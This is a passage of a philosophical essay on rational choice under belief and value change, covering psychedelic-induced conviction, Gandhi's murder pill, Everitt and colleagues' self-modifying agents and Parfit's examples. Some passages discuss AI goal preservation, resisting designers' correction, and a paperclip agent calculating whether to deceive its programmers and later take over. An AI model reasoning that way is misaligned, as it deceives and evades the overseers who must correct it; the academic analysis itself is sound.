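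In the LSQ case, if nothing the woman might learn could justify a credence of 0.99 that she can fly, then D is 0.99 minus her present credence. This removes the drug's whole effect, so her confidence doesn't change. Briggs also considers a drug that makes its taker falsely believe that God has come down from the clouds and told her that she can fly. A real announcement would be good evidence, so the later belief is now weak evidence that she can fly. If she gives a real announcement a probability of one in a thousand and taking the drug a probability of one half, then on Briggs's other figures, learning that she will become convinced she can fly should raise her credence only to about 0.003. If the probability of her taking the drug were only one in a hundred, her credence should rise to about 0.09, because the drug would be a less likely explanation of the belief.

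More realistic cases call for a smaller correction. Briggs discusses Patrick Maher's example of Persi, a magician so persuasive that his friend will fully believe whatever he reports about a coin toss. The friend is 90 per cent sure that Persi knows how the coin landed. If Persi is only guessing, he is right half the time, so a report of heads should leave the friend 95 per cent confident. The friend's later self will instead have a credence of 1, so D is 0.05. A source may therefore cause overconfidence and still be well worth hearing.

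We can apply the same rule to the accountant. Suppose that a distorted experience feels just like a favourable signal and also leaves her with a credence of 0.73 that teaching suits her. If q is one quarter, the probability that she comes back convinced is 0.75 × 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.58, and the probability that she comes back convinced and teaching suits her is 0.75 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.34. Her credence that teaching suits her, given that she comes back convinced, should therefore be 0.34/0.58, or about 0.59, so D is about 0.14. Her later self will be overconfident, but changing careers would still be the right choice, with an expected utility of 11.7. If q is 0.6, the corrected credence is about 0.47, and changing is worth only 9.5.

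Even in the second case, the retreat would not harm an accountant who reliably remembered this calculation. She would come back convinced, apply the correction and stay in her job. Going harms her only because people who feel convinced seldom discount the feeling as much as they had planned.

It can be hard to say in advance whether an experience will distort or improve a person's judgement. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a PhD at a university where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there will probably make her believe in God. She may think this would damage her standards of evidence, in which case her expected faith should not affect what she believes now. Or she may think that she has been missing a kind of evidence that the university will teach her to recognise, in which case it should. She may also expect some of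 each, as with Persi. Someone invited to a religious retreat or an ayahuasca ceremony faces the same three possibilities. Briggs's formula can't settle which one is right, because it only converts the person's opinion about the experience into a credence.

### How a psychedelic could produce conviction without evidence

LSQ is imaginary, but some people have suspected that real psychedelics have a milder effect of the same kind. Scott Alexander's *Why Were Early Psychedelicists So Weird?* (2016) describes several scientists who took them in the 1950s and 1960s. Timothy Leary, a Harvard psychologist, later wrote that hidden circuits in the brain would let people live in space. John Lilly, a neuroanatomist, believed that good and bad aliens were fighting to manipulate coincidences on Earth. Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, rejected the scientific consensus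 on HIV and thought he had met an extraterrestrial in the form of a glowing green raccoon.

Alexander was only about 30 per cent confident in his suspicion that the drugs were responsible, which seems about as much as the evidence supports. Worried that he had picked out the strangest cases, he looked up two leading researchers he had not heard of, Humphry Osmond and John Smythies. Osmond had taken up telepathy and vitamin cures for schizophrenia, and Smythies had written a book that linked consciousness to the geometry of space. But this is still a handful of people with no comparison group. Lilly was odd before he tried LSD, and people with unusual ideas may be more willing to experiment on themselves.

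A commenter on Alexander's post suggested that a drug experience can mislead someone without any special effect on the brain. Someone who has heard that illegal drugs always ruin people might take mushrooms and feel better for it. That person correctly learns that the warning was exaggerated, but may then wrongly infer that official opinion is worthless on every other subject too.

The best-known theory of a more direct effect is the relaxed-beliefs model, which the neuroscientists Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston published in 2019. It builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. High-level expectations, such as a person's settled beliefs about who they are, shape how the brain interprets lower-level signals. Each expectation has a weight, called its precision, and the greater the weight, the less a surprising signal can change the expectation. Classic psychedelics,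 such as psilocybin and LSD, act mainly on the brain's serotonin 2A receptors. According to the model, this reduces the weight of high-level expectations, so signals that they would normally override may revise them.

The model gives an attractive explanation of why psychedelics might help with depression. A man convinced he is worthless dismisses every kindness as pity. If a psychedelic loosens that conviction for a few hours, he may take kindness at face value and go on doing so afterwards. But loosening a belief helps only if the person held it more firmly than the evidence justified, and many beliefs are firm because they rest on a great deal of evidence.

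Suppose someone has a credence of 0.001 that strangers on the bus are sending her messages. She then notices a coincidence that is nine times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, her credence should rise to about 0.009. If a drug has loosened her disbelief so that she starts from 0.1, the same coincidence takes her to 0.5. She has weighed the coincidence correctly, but her starting credence no longer reflects what she knew about strangers on buses. In Briggs's terms, she should expect D to be large for beliefs that were well founded, and small or even negative for those that were not.

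The relaxed-beliefs model is still a hypothesis. Researchers can measure changes in communication between brain regions, but they can't tell from a scan how strongly someone holds a particular belief. The model also doesn't explain on its own why people come away from a trip with new certainties, since loosening their beliefs might be expected to leave them with doubts.

In 2024 Hugh McGovern and colleagues proposed an explanation of false insights under psychedelics. An insight is a sudden understanding that comes with a feeling of "aha", which makes the new idea seem true. The feeling is ordinarily a useful guide, because ideas that come with it are more often right than wrong. McGovern and colleagues suggest that psychedelics make insights, including false ones, more frequent and more intense. When a person's usual expectations loosen, they have more new ideas, and a strong feeling of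 insight can turn one of these into a lasting belief. After the drug wears off, the belief may shape how the person interprets later events, which then seem to confirm it.

The laboratory evidence for this account comes mainly from sober people. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed 300 participants statements in which one word was scrambled, and asked them to solve the anagram and judge whether the statement was true. Participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false, and the effect was strongest when solving it produced an "aha". The feeling came from the anagram, but participants seem to have taken it as a sign that the whole statement was true. In larger experiments published in 2022, Laukkonen and colleagues found the same effect for statements about how the world works, such as the claim that people's core qualities are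 fixed. The effect appeared only when the statement and the "aha" came at the same moment.

Hilary Grimmer and colleagues, also in 2022, produced "aha" feelings for wrong answers. They showed people words on a common theme, then an anagram that looked like another word on that theme but unscrambled to something else. Many participants saw the expected word and felt they had solved the puzzle. These false insights felt weaker than correct ones.

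Because of that difference in strength, a sober person can treat a strong feeling of insight as some evidence that the idea is right. A psychedelic might strengthen the feeling for true and false ideas alike, and then its strength would no longer help to tell them apart. In the same way, confidence that you can fly is no evidence that you can if everyone on LSQ has it. The experiments do not show that this happens, and the shifts they found, in ratings made on the spot, are very different from believing in aliens for decades. But given these results, a maximiser can reasonably think that q is above zero, and that it will be hard to tell from the experience itself when a distortion has occurred.

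### Which insights may be real

In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), the philosopher Chris Letheby argues against the suspicion that psychedelics heal people by deceiving them. He holds that the benefits of psychedelic therapy come mainly from changes in how people see themselves and do not depend on beliefs about a hidden reality. A patient can feel less trapped by the thought that she is a failure without believing that the universe is conscious. Letheby accepts naturalism, the view that only the natural world exists, and therefore accepts that many visions of a cosmic mind or a divine presence are false.

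Letheby also thinks that people can gain several kinds of knowledge in this way. Someone whose sense of self fades during a trip, while experience continues, learns first-hand that this sense is not fixed. A patient may recognise a motive or resentment she had avoided thinking about, or learn to attend to her thoughts without getting caught up in them. She may also come to appreciate the importance of something she already knew, as one of the retreat participants did with forgiving oneself. The experience can also help indirectly, since someone who recovers from depression may find it easier to think and learn.

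These are good examples of what a psychedelic could teach a person who is sitting still with their eyes closed. They receive no new information about the stars or the afterlife, but they already have what they need to discover something about their own mind. The weakness in the argument is that a false discovery about oneself can feel just as deep and do just as much good. A man may feel much better after a trip in which he concludes that his troubles began with his father's coldness, even if his father was kind. Letheby does not claim that every psychedelic insight is true, and his defence leaves people to examine each one when they are sober.

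To do that, a person should first ask whether they would probably have had the conviction even if it were false. If the accountant's guide spent the week praising people who had left office jobs, her new wish to teach is poor evidence that teaching suits her. A commenter on Alexander's post who had taken LSD several times described coming up with countless theories for two to four days after each trip. The revelations varied so much that the commenter found it easier to accept that even the most convincing paranormal belief could come from the drug. If similar experiences convince people of incompatible things, feeling certain can't be a reliable guide to who is right.

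The next step is to check the insight against evidence from outside the trip. The accountant can spend a fortnight helping in a school, or ask teachers who have known her for years whether they can picture her in a classroom. A woman who has concluded that she resents her mother can reread old letters, or notice how she feels the next time her mother phones. The man with the cold father can ask his sister about him. These checks are imperfect, but unlike the memory of having felt certain, they can count against the insight.

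The belief that a loving mind pervades the universe has no agreed consequence of this kind. Someone who had no reason to believe it before the trip should ask whether the experience would have been any less likely in a universe without such a mind. If they think a drug acting on the brain would have produced it either way, their credence should not change. A religious person may answer differently, but the difference then comes from their prior beliefs about how God makes himself known.

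Waiting also helps, but only to a limited extent. Briggs accepts that a scientist at a small university who believes he has made a breakthrough should lower his confidence at once if he knows that most scientists in his position find good reasons to doubt their discoveries within three months. Similarly, someone who wakes up certain of a revelation should be less confident if they know that most people who check their own revelations find good reasons to give them up. But if people give up a revelation only because the mood has faded, their change of mind is no evidence against it. Nor does a belief become more credible just by lasting, because a distortion can last too.

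This is a serious problem for any check the person makes alone, because the drug may have altered the judgement they are checking with. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking rule to van Fraassen's forward-looking one, to cover forgetting and other changes for the worse. Someone who suspects such a change may do better to rely on their earlier beliefs. The accountant would therefore benefit from writing down, before the retreat, what she believes about teaching, why, and what would change her mind, and from leaving a copy with a friend who is not going.

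Such checks can change the original decision. Suppose they catch half of all distortions, and the accountant stays in her job whenever they do. The net gain from the experience becomes 2(1 − q) − 2q × ½, or 2 − 3q, so the experience is worth having if q is below two thirds. If the checks also lead her to reject one in five of the true signals in favour of teaching, the limit falls to about 0.62. This is still higher than the limit of one half without checks, but it applies only if she makes the checks before resigning.

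## Why a maximiser protects its utility function, and when it should not

The accountant's checks work only because she still wants the same things when she makes them. Suppose instead that the retreat left her caring about nothing except meditation. She would know as much about teaching and accountancy as before and reason about both correctly, but she would no longer care whether she did either well. pwno refused psilocybin to avoid this kind of change, and a well-known thought experiment about Gandhi shows how such a refusal can be rational.

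*Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. He knows what the pill does, so he expects that if he takes it he will murder people. He thinks that would be bad, so he refuses.

Gandhi chooses by his present utility function, so it makes no difference that he would be pleased with the killings later. Suppose that he now assigns a utility of −100 to each murder, that after taking the pill he would assign +100, and that he would kill ten people. By his present function, taking the pill scores −1,000 and refusing it scores 0, even though taking it would score +1,000 by his later function.

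The argument doesn't depend on Gandhi's goodness. Arbital applies it to an imaginary machine that always does whatever it expects will lead to the most paperclips. If the machine stopped pursuing paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so it has the same sort of reason as Gandhi to keep its goal.

An agent that wants to keep its values may not understand what changes to itself will do. It may then change its values by accident, or be so cautious that it never alters itself. People considering a powerful drug are in much the same position.

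In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave the argument its general form. He used the word "drive" for a tendency that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless its designers counteract it. He argued that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification (goal preservation), because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still pursuing it. He allowed that a few exceptional systems would want to change theirs.

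In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the idea on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He found that rational choice favours keeping one's desires, but only in the weak sense that Sia is more likely to choose options that preserve them than if she picked an option at random. Gallow also points out that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. Keeping one's utility function is likewise useful for almost any goal, but an agent may still have to give up more than it gains by doing so.

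### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In 2016 Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. At each step of their model, an agent acts and then receives an observation from its environment. Each action combines an ordinary action in the world with a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. In a second version, the agent chooses its next policy, which is the rule that determines what it does in each situation.

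Everitt and colleagues then define three agents that evaluate their futures differently. Write u₁ for the agent's present utility function, u₂ for the one it will have after the first step, and so on. Write h₁ for what has happened in the world by the end of the first step, and γ for a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. A hedonistic agent scores each stage of its future by the utility function it will have by then:

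E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …],

where E stands for the expected value. An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both use the present function throughout:

E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …].

The ignorant agent expects its present policy to choose all its future actions, even if it is about to replace that policy. The realistic agent knows that after a modification, the modified agent will choose them.

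Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a program. It receives a reward for winning, and its utility function counts that reward. It then finds a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives the highest score to everything that could happen.

To see how each agent responds, suppose ten equally weighted games are left, and a win is worth 1 and anything else 0. An agent has a 0.6 chance of winning each game if it tries. If it types the command, it will no longer prefer one move to another and will lose every game.

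| Agent | Expected utility of keeping its function | Expected utility of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps its function |

The hedonistic agent gives itself a score of 10 because its new function will score every lost game as 1. The ignorant agent scores the games correctly but wrongly assumes it will still try to win them. Only the realistic agent predicts that it would lose and counts those losses as losses.

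Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, no policy does better than always choosing the function that gives everything a score of 1. No utility in the model can be higher than 1, so the total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that limit. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 10. The result does not depend on the agent's mistaken belief that it will keep following its present policy, because a hedonistic agent that correctly foresaw its later conduct would make the same change.

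The theorem about the ignorant agent compares two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step. The agent assigns them the same value because it expects the same actions and observations to follow and scores them with the same utility function. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself, and might damage its own ability to act.

The realistic agent is the one that fits Omohundro's description. If its first policy is the best one by its initial utility function, then every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function. To prove this, suppose the agent is about to take an action and could also switch to a new policy that would act badly after a certain observation. It could instead take the same action and keep its present policy. The next observation has the same probabilities either way, but the new policy does no better after any observation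 and worse after one of them. The switch therefore has a lower expected utility, and an agent that picks the best option will not make it. The agent reaches the next step with a policy that still acts well, so the same reasoning applies there.

The theorem allows harmless changes. The agent may rewrite itself to calculate faster, or even adopt a different utility function, as long as it will do equally good things in the situations it actually reaches. Likewise, a human maximiser has no reason to fear a change of values that will never affect what they do. If someone comes to value whales more than dolphins but will never be able to help one rather than the other, the change is no loss as judged by their old values.

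Goal preservation therefore follows only for an agent that foresees how it will behave after the change and judges that behaviour by its present utility function. People sometimes fail to do one or the other. A student who plans to take a drug for a week and then finish his thesis, without asking whether he will still want to finish it, is reasoning like the ignorant agent. A person who joins a sect because all its members are delighted to belong may be reasoning like the hedonistic agent. The members' delight is a reason to join only if the person's present utility function values delight, whatever it is about.

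The hedonistic agent wireheads, since it gets satisfaction without winning any games. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" more narrowly, for tampering with the reward or evidence that comes from outside, and their theorem does not rule this out. The realistic chess player will not rewrite its utility function, but because that function counts reward, it would have a good reason to make the chess program reward lost games if it could. Likewise, a person who values only pleasure would have a good reason to take Drug B, the pleasure drug from the LessWrong thread.

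### What the theorem leaves out

Three features of the model limit what it can tell us about drugs and retreats.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, and say that later work should relax this assumption. Someone considering psilocybin has at best a probability for each of several possible changes, and must average over them.

The agent can also take any action in the world with or without the modification, so in the proof it could "take the same action and keep its present policy". A depressed person considering a drug often can't do that. If the same drug brings both relief and the risk of changed values, refusing the change means refusing the relief. The theorem shows that value change is not worth having when the person can get everything else without it, but not that they should avoid it no matter what they have to give up.

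Finally, the model assumes that neither the agent's utility functions nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications themselves. So no one treats the agent differently because its values have changed, and the agent has no preference about which utility function it has. Most cases where a maximiser should welcome value change violate this assumption.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that goal preservation can cause problems. An agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and an agent meant to learn what to value by gradually changing its function will prefer to stop learning. The second problem applies to people too, since someone who thinks every new enthusiasm replaces their utility function will have a reason to avoid anything that might inspire one.

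We can avoid this problem by treating the person as uncertain about what they value, using Pettigrew's method for unknown utilities. If pwno thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he has always wanted to join a charity and a 0.3 chance that the drug would create the wish, he should treat joining partly as a discovery and partly as a loss.

### The timing objection

The argument so far rests on the assumption that an agent has a reason to keep its goals because it needs them to achieve those goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, but they argue that an agent does nothing irrational merely by dropping a goal.

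The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as choosing suitable means to one's ends, as distinct from choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Omohundro's argument is supposed to work for any agent, whatever its ends, so it can appeal only to instrumental rationality. But a person who wants to get to Paris and does not buy a ticket can resolve the inconsistency either by buying the ticket or by giving up wanting to go.

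One example from Southan and his co-authors, simplified by a critic on LessWrong, is a woman called Marian who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day, she can press a button that preserves this goal. If she doesn't press it, she will lose interest overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. Southan and his co-authors would say that she never has a goal while failing to take the means it requires, because she works towards the goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second, when she does nothing about the wall.

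The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply. They think it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to an end, but not when the missing means is the goal itself. In that case, the agent fails to achieve the goal only after it has stopped having it. The critic answered that passing up a step one knows to be necessary is enough to make one irrational, and Marian does that while she still has the goal.

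Other readers thought the argument worked only for extremely short-sighted agents. One imagined a machine that can take either of two actions. Both immediately produce ten paperclips, but one also makes the machine want cakes. If the machine counts only the next ten paperclips, it can choose either action, but if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it must avoid the one that changes its goal. Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant and that the real disagreement was about what it means to have a goal.

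In Southan's example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. One reader argued that, judged by the goal she held on Monday, she should expect one failure if she drops it and none if she keeps it. Southan counted no failures either way, because if she drops the goal on Monday, it is no longer hers on Tuesday.

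These two ways of counting correspond to two different utility functions, and the axioms permit both. The first gives a low score to any outcome in which Ronya turns down cake, so she should keep her goal. The second does so only if she still wants to eat the cake at the time, so she would be indifferent to losing her goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent too, but Ronya would not be mistaken about what she will do afterwards.

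The timing objection doesn't help a strict utility-maximiser with the first kind of function. If its present function ranks blue walls above unfinished ones, not pressing the button is already the wrong choice on the first day. Southan may still be right that an agent can have looser goals and drop them without being irrational. One reader doubted that a goal with no desire behind it is really a goal, and Southan said he was working on that question.

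The objection is most useful as a reminder that people want many things only for as long as the desire lasts. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called such desires conditional on their own persistence. A man who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to go only if he still feels like it then, so losing the wish deprives him of nothing. But he may want his daughter to be safe even if he stops caring about her, and would be horrified by a pill that made him stop. The retreat participant who found alcohol "irrelevant" after psilocybin probably lost a conditional desire. Before taking a drug, a maximiser should therefore work out which of their present wishes they want fulfilled even if they stop having them, because only the loss of those wishes counts against taking the drug.

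### Many small changes

A drug or a retreat is more likely to shift a person's values slightly than to turn a pacifist into a murderer. Slight shifts are harder to refuse, especially if something good comes with them. Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and could save lives by giving the money to charity. He then receives the same offer again and again.

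Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would be willing to stop at 95 per cent of his former pacifism. But after five pills, the decision is made by a Gandhi who cares a little less about pacifism and is comfortable with falling to 90. At 90, he is comfortable with 85, and so on until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

Some numbers show why each step can look worthwhile. Suppose that each million dollars is worth 1 to Gandhi, and that he puts the loss from taking k pills at k²/10, so that the first few hardly matter and the later ones matter more and more. The total value of k pills by his original function is then

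k − k²/10.

This is 0.9 for one pill, peaks at 2.5 for five, and falls to 2.4 for six. But suppose that after each pill, Gandhi measures the loss from his current level of pacifism. After five pills, his new function treats the sixth as a first pill, worth 0.9, and every further pill looks just as good. By the original function, however, ten pills are worth nothing and a hundred are worth −900.

Each of these Gandhis judges the next pill correctly by his own standard, but each pill changes both the situation and that standard. If the original Gandhi knows that his later selves will keep taking pills, his only options are to take none or all hundred, and he should refuse the first pill. He then misses the 2.5 he could have gained by taking five and stopping.

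Gallow describes two views about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices like this. A sophisticated chooser works out what its later selves will do and takes that as given when it makes the first choice. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even when doing so no longer maximises expected utility. A resolute Gandhi could take five pills and stop. A strict utility-maximiser can't be resolute, because at the sixth pill it will do whatever scores highest by the utility function it has by then.

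The maximiser needs something that will change its later choice. Alexander suggests a "Schelling fence", a fixed line that Gandhi commits to defend. He might swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. In the example, the 95 per cent Gandhi expects to gain 2.5 from another five pills, so the possessions must be worth more than that to him. He must also still care about them after taking the pills, just as an oath works only if he still respects oaths.

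This is a form of precommitment, and it works best if other people can see when Gandhi crosses the line. A friend can count his pills much more easily than they can tell whether he has become 6 per cent less reluctant to kill, a change Gandhi himself may not notice. Someone who plans to take a psychedelic several times has the same reason to fix the number of sessions beforehand, rather than plan to stop when their values begin to shift.

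### When a change pays by present standards

In the cases so far, Gandhi accepts some value change for money he could spend on other things he cares about. In other cases, the change itself brings about what the agent wants, most obviously when other people respond to it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists such situations as exceptions to goal preservation, because how other agents act may depend on that agent's goals.

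Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* has the best-known example. An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

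The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. He takes it and tells the robber that he loves his children and would like them killed. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can't use them to get the safe open. The robber also has less reason to fear him as a witness, and would do best to leave before the police arrive.

Suppose that the man assigns a utility of −1,000 to his family's death. He puts its probability at 0.8 if he stays sober, whether he gives in or not, and at 0.1 if he takes the drug. He also subtracts 10 for the danger that he will hurt someone while he is out of his mind. Staying sober then has an expected utility of −800, and taking the drug has an expected utility of −110. So he should take the drug, even though it will make him choose badly, because he now cares about his family. The plan also depends on the robber believing that the man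 isn't pretending, since otherwise the robber has no reason to stop making threats.

Parfit's drug wears off, but James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström describe an artificial agent that makes a permanent change for a similar reason. The agent's goal is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips, but its programmers are questioning it and will not let it become more powerful unless they trust it. By its own standards, it would do best to keep this goal and fool them. If it can't do that well enough, it may do better to become an agent that they can rightly trust. Its new goals would then not lead it to turn people into paperclips, even after it became powerful enough to do so.

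Whether the agent should change its goals or only pretend to depends on how well it can lie. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips if it deceived the programmers and later took over, 200 if it truly changed its goals and they let it carry on, and none if they shut it down. It thinks a lie has a 0.1 chance of working and a real change a 0.9 chance. Lying then yields an expected 100 paperclips and changing yields 180, so it changes. If the chance of a successful lie were above 0.18, it would lie. The agent could also alter its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would be terrible for it. A blackmailer who knows this has nothing to gain by threatening it.

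People also have some reason to change what they care about in order to be trusted, since most of them are bad at faking it. A nurse who finds her patients tedious might welcome an experience that made her like them, even if she doesn't value liking them for its own sake, because they would confide in her more and she could treat them better.

Gallow describes a case where an agent benefits from changing its goals even though nobody else is involved. Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. But pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want to press the left again. She could protect her present goal by pressing neither, but then she would never press the left button, whereas she can press it every other time if she lets her goals change back and forth. A person who wants to write one good novel about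 religious faith may be in a similar position if they have to become a believer to write it, and believing would make them care more about prayer than about novels.

### Preferences about preferences

The LessWrong commenter who wished to like healthier food had a desire about their own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire in 1971. pwno accepted changes in preferences when the new preferences were consistent with the old ones, and expected utility makes this condition more precise.

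Suppose the commenter assigns 6 to being fit and 3 to enjoying a meal, and subtracts 4 for having to eat something they dislike. Crisps score 3 and disliked vegetables score 6 − 4 = 2, so they eat crisps. If they came to enjoy vegetables, a meal of them would score 6 + 3 = 9, a gain of 6 by their existing utility function. That function would stay the same, because it would still count fitness and enjoyment exactly as before. Only their taste in food would change. Much of what people call a change in their preferences is like this, and a maximiser has no general reason to resist it.

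Other second-order desires are for the new desire itself. A selfish man may think that he ought to care about strangers, and want to care about them even if it makes him poorer and no happier. His present utility function then gives some value to having a different one. Suppose he values becoming more generous at 8, and expects that he would then give away money whose other uses he now values at 5. He should accept the change, because it scores 3 more than staying as he is. If he expected to give away his children's school fees as well, and valued those at 10, he should refuse, because the other things he cares about would outweigh his wish to be generous.

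*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about an agent's reasons to preserve itself. Something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. The same is true of value change. A change that defeats one of a person's goals may serve the rest well enough to be worth having, and a change that fulfils a second-order desire may ruin everything else.

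A utility function may also give weight to growth. Some people would be disappointed to have the same values at sixty as at twenty, even though they can't say what they would like to value instead. They have some reason to seek out experiences that might change them, but they need to be clear about what they count as growth. If any change counts, the murder pill would produce a lot of growth, and only their other values give them a reason to refuse it. If growth means becoming more patient, more honest or better able to understand other people, they already have some idea which changes would count, and can estimate how likely an experience is to produce one.

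### The condition for accepting a change

The rule that covers all these cases is that a strict maximiser should accept a change of values if and only if accepting it has a higher expected utility, by its present function, than the best available alternative:

EU₁(accept the change) > EU₁(best alternative).

The subscript means that the agent scores both sides with its present utility function, u₁. The probabilities on the left must account for what the changed self will do. If the two sides are equal, the agent may choose either.

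To work out the left-hand side, the person adds up the benefits of the change, such as relief from depression, any advantage from other people's reactions, and any value they now place on being different, then subtracts what they expect to lose because their later self will pursue other things. This loss depends on how much their behaviour will change. Someone who returns from a retreat loving nature and now spends Sunday afternoons in the woods instead of watching television has lost very little by their old standards, however profound the change felt. Someone who abandons a half-finished cure for a disease may have lost a great deal, unless a colleague can finish it.

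Suppose a depressed scientist values the relief a drug would bring at 10, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it will make her give up research she values at 20. The drug's expected utility is 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, so she should prefer it to doing nothing. pwno, who was not seeking treatment, might value feeling more cheerful at only 2. If he faced the same risk to a project he valued at 20, his total would be −4, and he would be right to refuse. Neither result shows that value change is good or bad in itself.

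The scientist should also look for other ways to get the relief. If psychotherapy would bring a benefit of 8 without endangering her research, she should choose it over the drug. Everitt's realistic agent always has an option like this, which gives it the same benefit and lets it keep its values.

A strict maximiser's later self may be entirely happy with whatever she becomes, but the maximiser counts that happiness only to the extent that her present utility function does. To give her later values a weight of their own, she would need a different rule of choice or a present utility function that already respects them.

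## Choosing for a later self with different values

A person who takes psilocybin at thirty may live with the effects until they are ninety. If the drug changes their values, their later self will live for sixty years with a choice that suited their earlier values. A strict maximiser still judges the choice only by the utility function it has at thirty.

The usual defence of choosing by present values is that an agent can act only on what it cares about at the time, which may include its later self's satisfaction. But a person's present values have no special claim to be right. They came from upbringing, friends and luck, and the person will probably lose some of them whatever choice they make. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, note that traditional decision theory assumes stable preferences, which hides the problem.

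The problem is most serious for personally transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these can change someone's core preferences, their life goals and how they go about the world. Falling in love, losing a close relative or converting to a religion may change all of these, unlike tasting Vegemite for the first time. The change can also be gradual. Someone may have coffee with an acquaintance, then dinner a week later, without being transformed by either, yet find after thirty years of marriage to that person that hardly any of their old plans are left.

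### Decisions that change the decider

In 2006 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that rational choice does not extend to what she called big decisions. These change the core of a person's beliefs and desires, usually permanently, and she thought they make the chooser in a sense a different person. We judge whether a choice is rational by comparing it with the chooser's beliefs and desires. A big decision involves one set before the choice and another after, which may support opposite verdicts, and the person has no third set to decide between them.

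Ullmann-Margalit's argument is too strong if it means that decision theory has no answer. A strict maximiser judges by the earlier self's values and can do so consistently. The argument is better read as an objection that this standard is arbitrary, since the later self could equally defend using its own values.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. To hold his later self to these ideals, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should "think that I cease to exist" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

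His wife may one day face a middle-aged man who has her husband's memories and wants his land back. He can release her from her promise if he is the man she made it to. Otherwise nobody can, because that young man no longer exists.

There is some reason not to take the young Russian's description literally. The encyclopedia reports studies in which people treated moral traits and personality as most central to who someone is, and saw negative and unwanted changes as more drastic than others. He might not have talked of ceasing to exist if he had expected to become more generous, so his remark may express disapproval of his later self as much as a belief about identity.

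### Three ways to avoid the conflict

Pettigrew thinks that people can choose rationally in these cases, but he rejects three simpler accounts of how to do so.

According to what Pettigrew calls the unchanging utility solution, people's values never really change. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays values the pleasure of eating equally on both days, so they should order chocolate for Friday. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream but not for Aneri, an imaginary woman choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. With her present values she would find police work frustrating, but the job would probably make her value conformity more, and then it would suit her. The only thing she values throughout is getting what she wants at the time. If that were her whole utility function, she would have to accept any change,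 however drastic, that left her later self slightly better satisfied. The hedonistic chess player made the same calculation when it rewrote its utility function.

This account also assigns no value to working towards a goal. Pettigrew imagines a writer who longs to have finished a novel but will stop caring once it is done. She never gets what she wants while she wants it, yet it seems rational for her to write the book.

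Another proposal, the utility of utility solution, is to follow one's preferences about preferences. A solemn man who would like to value frivolity a little more has a reason to spend time with a friend who already does. But these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. Someone may be glad not to want children, then become a devoted parent and be just as glad to feel that devotion. It is also unclear why the higher-order preference should take priority. A man who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel could learn to love Handel, or he could give up the wish, which may only be snobbery.

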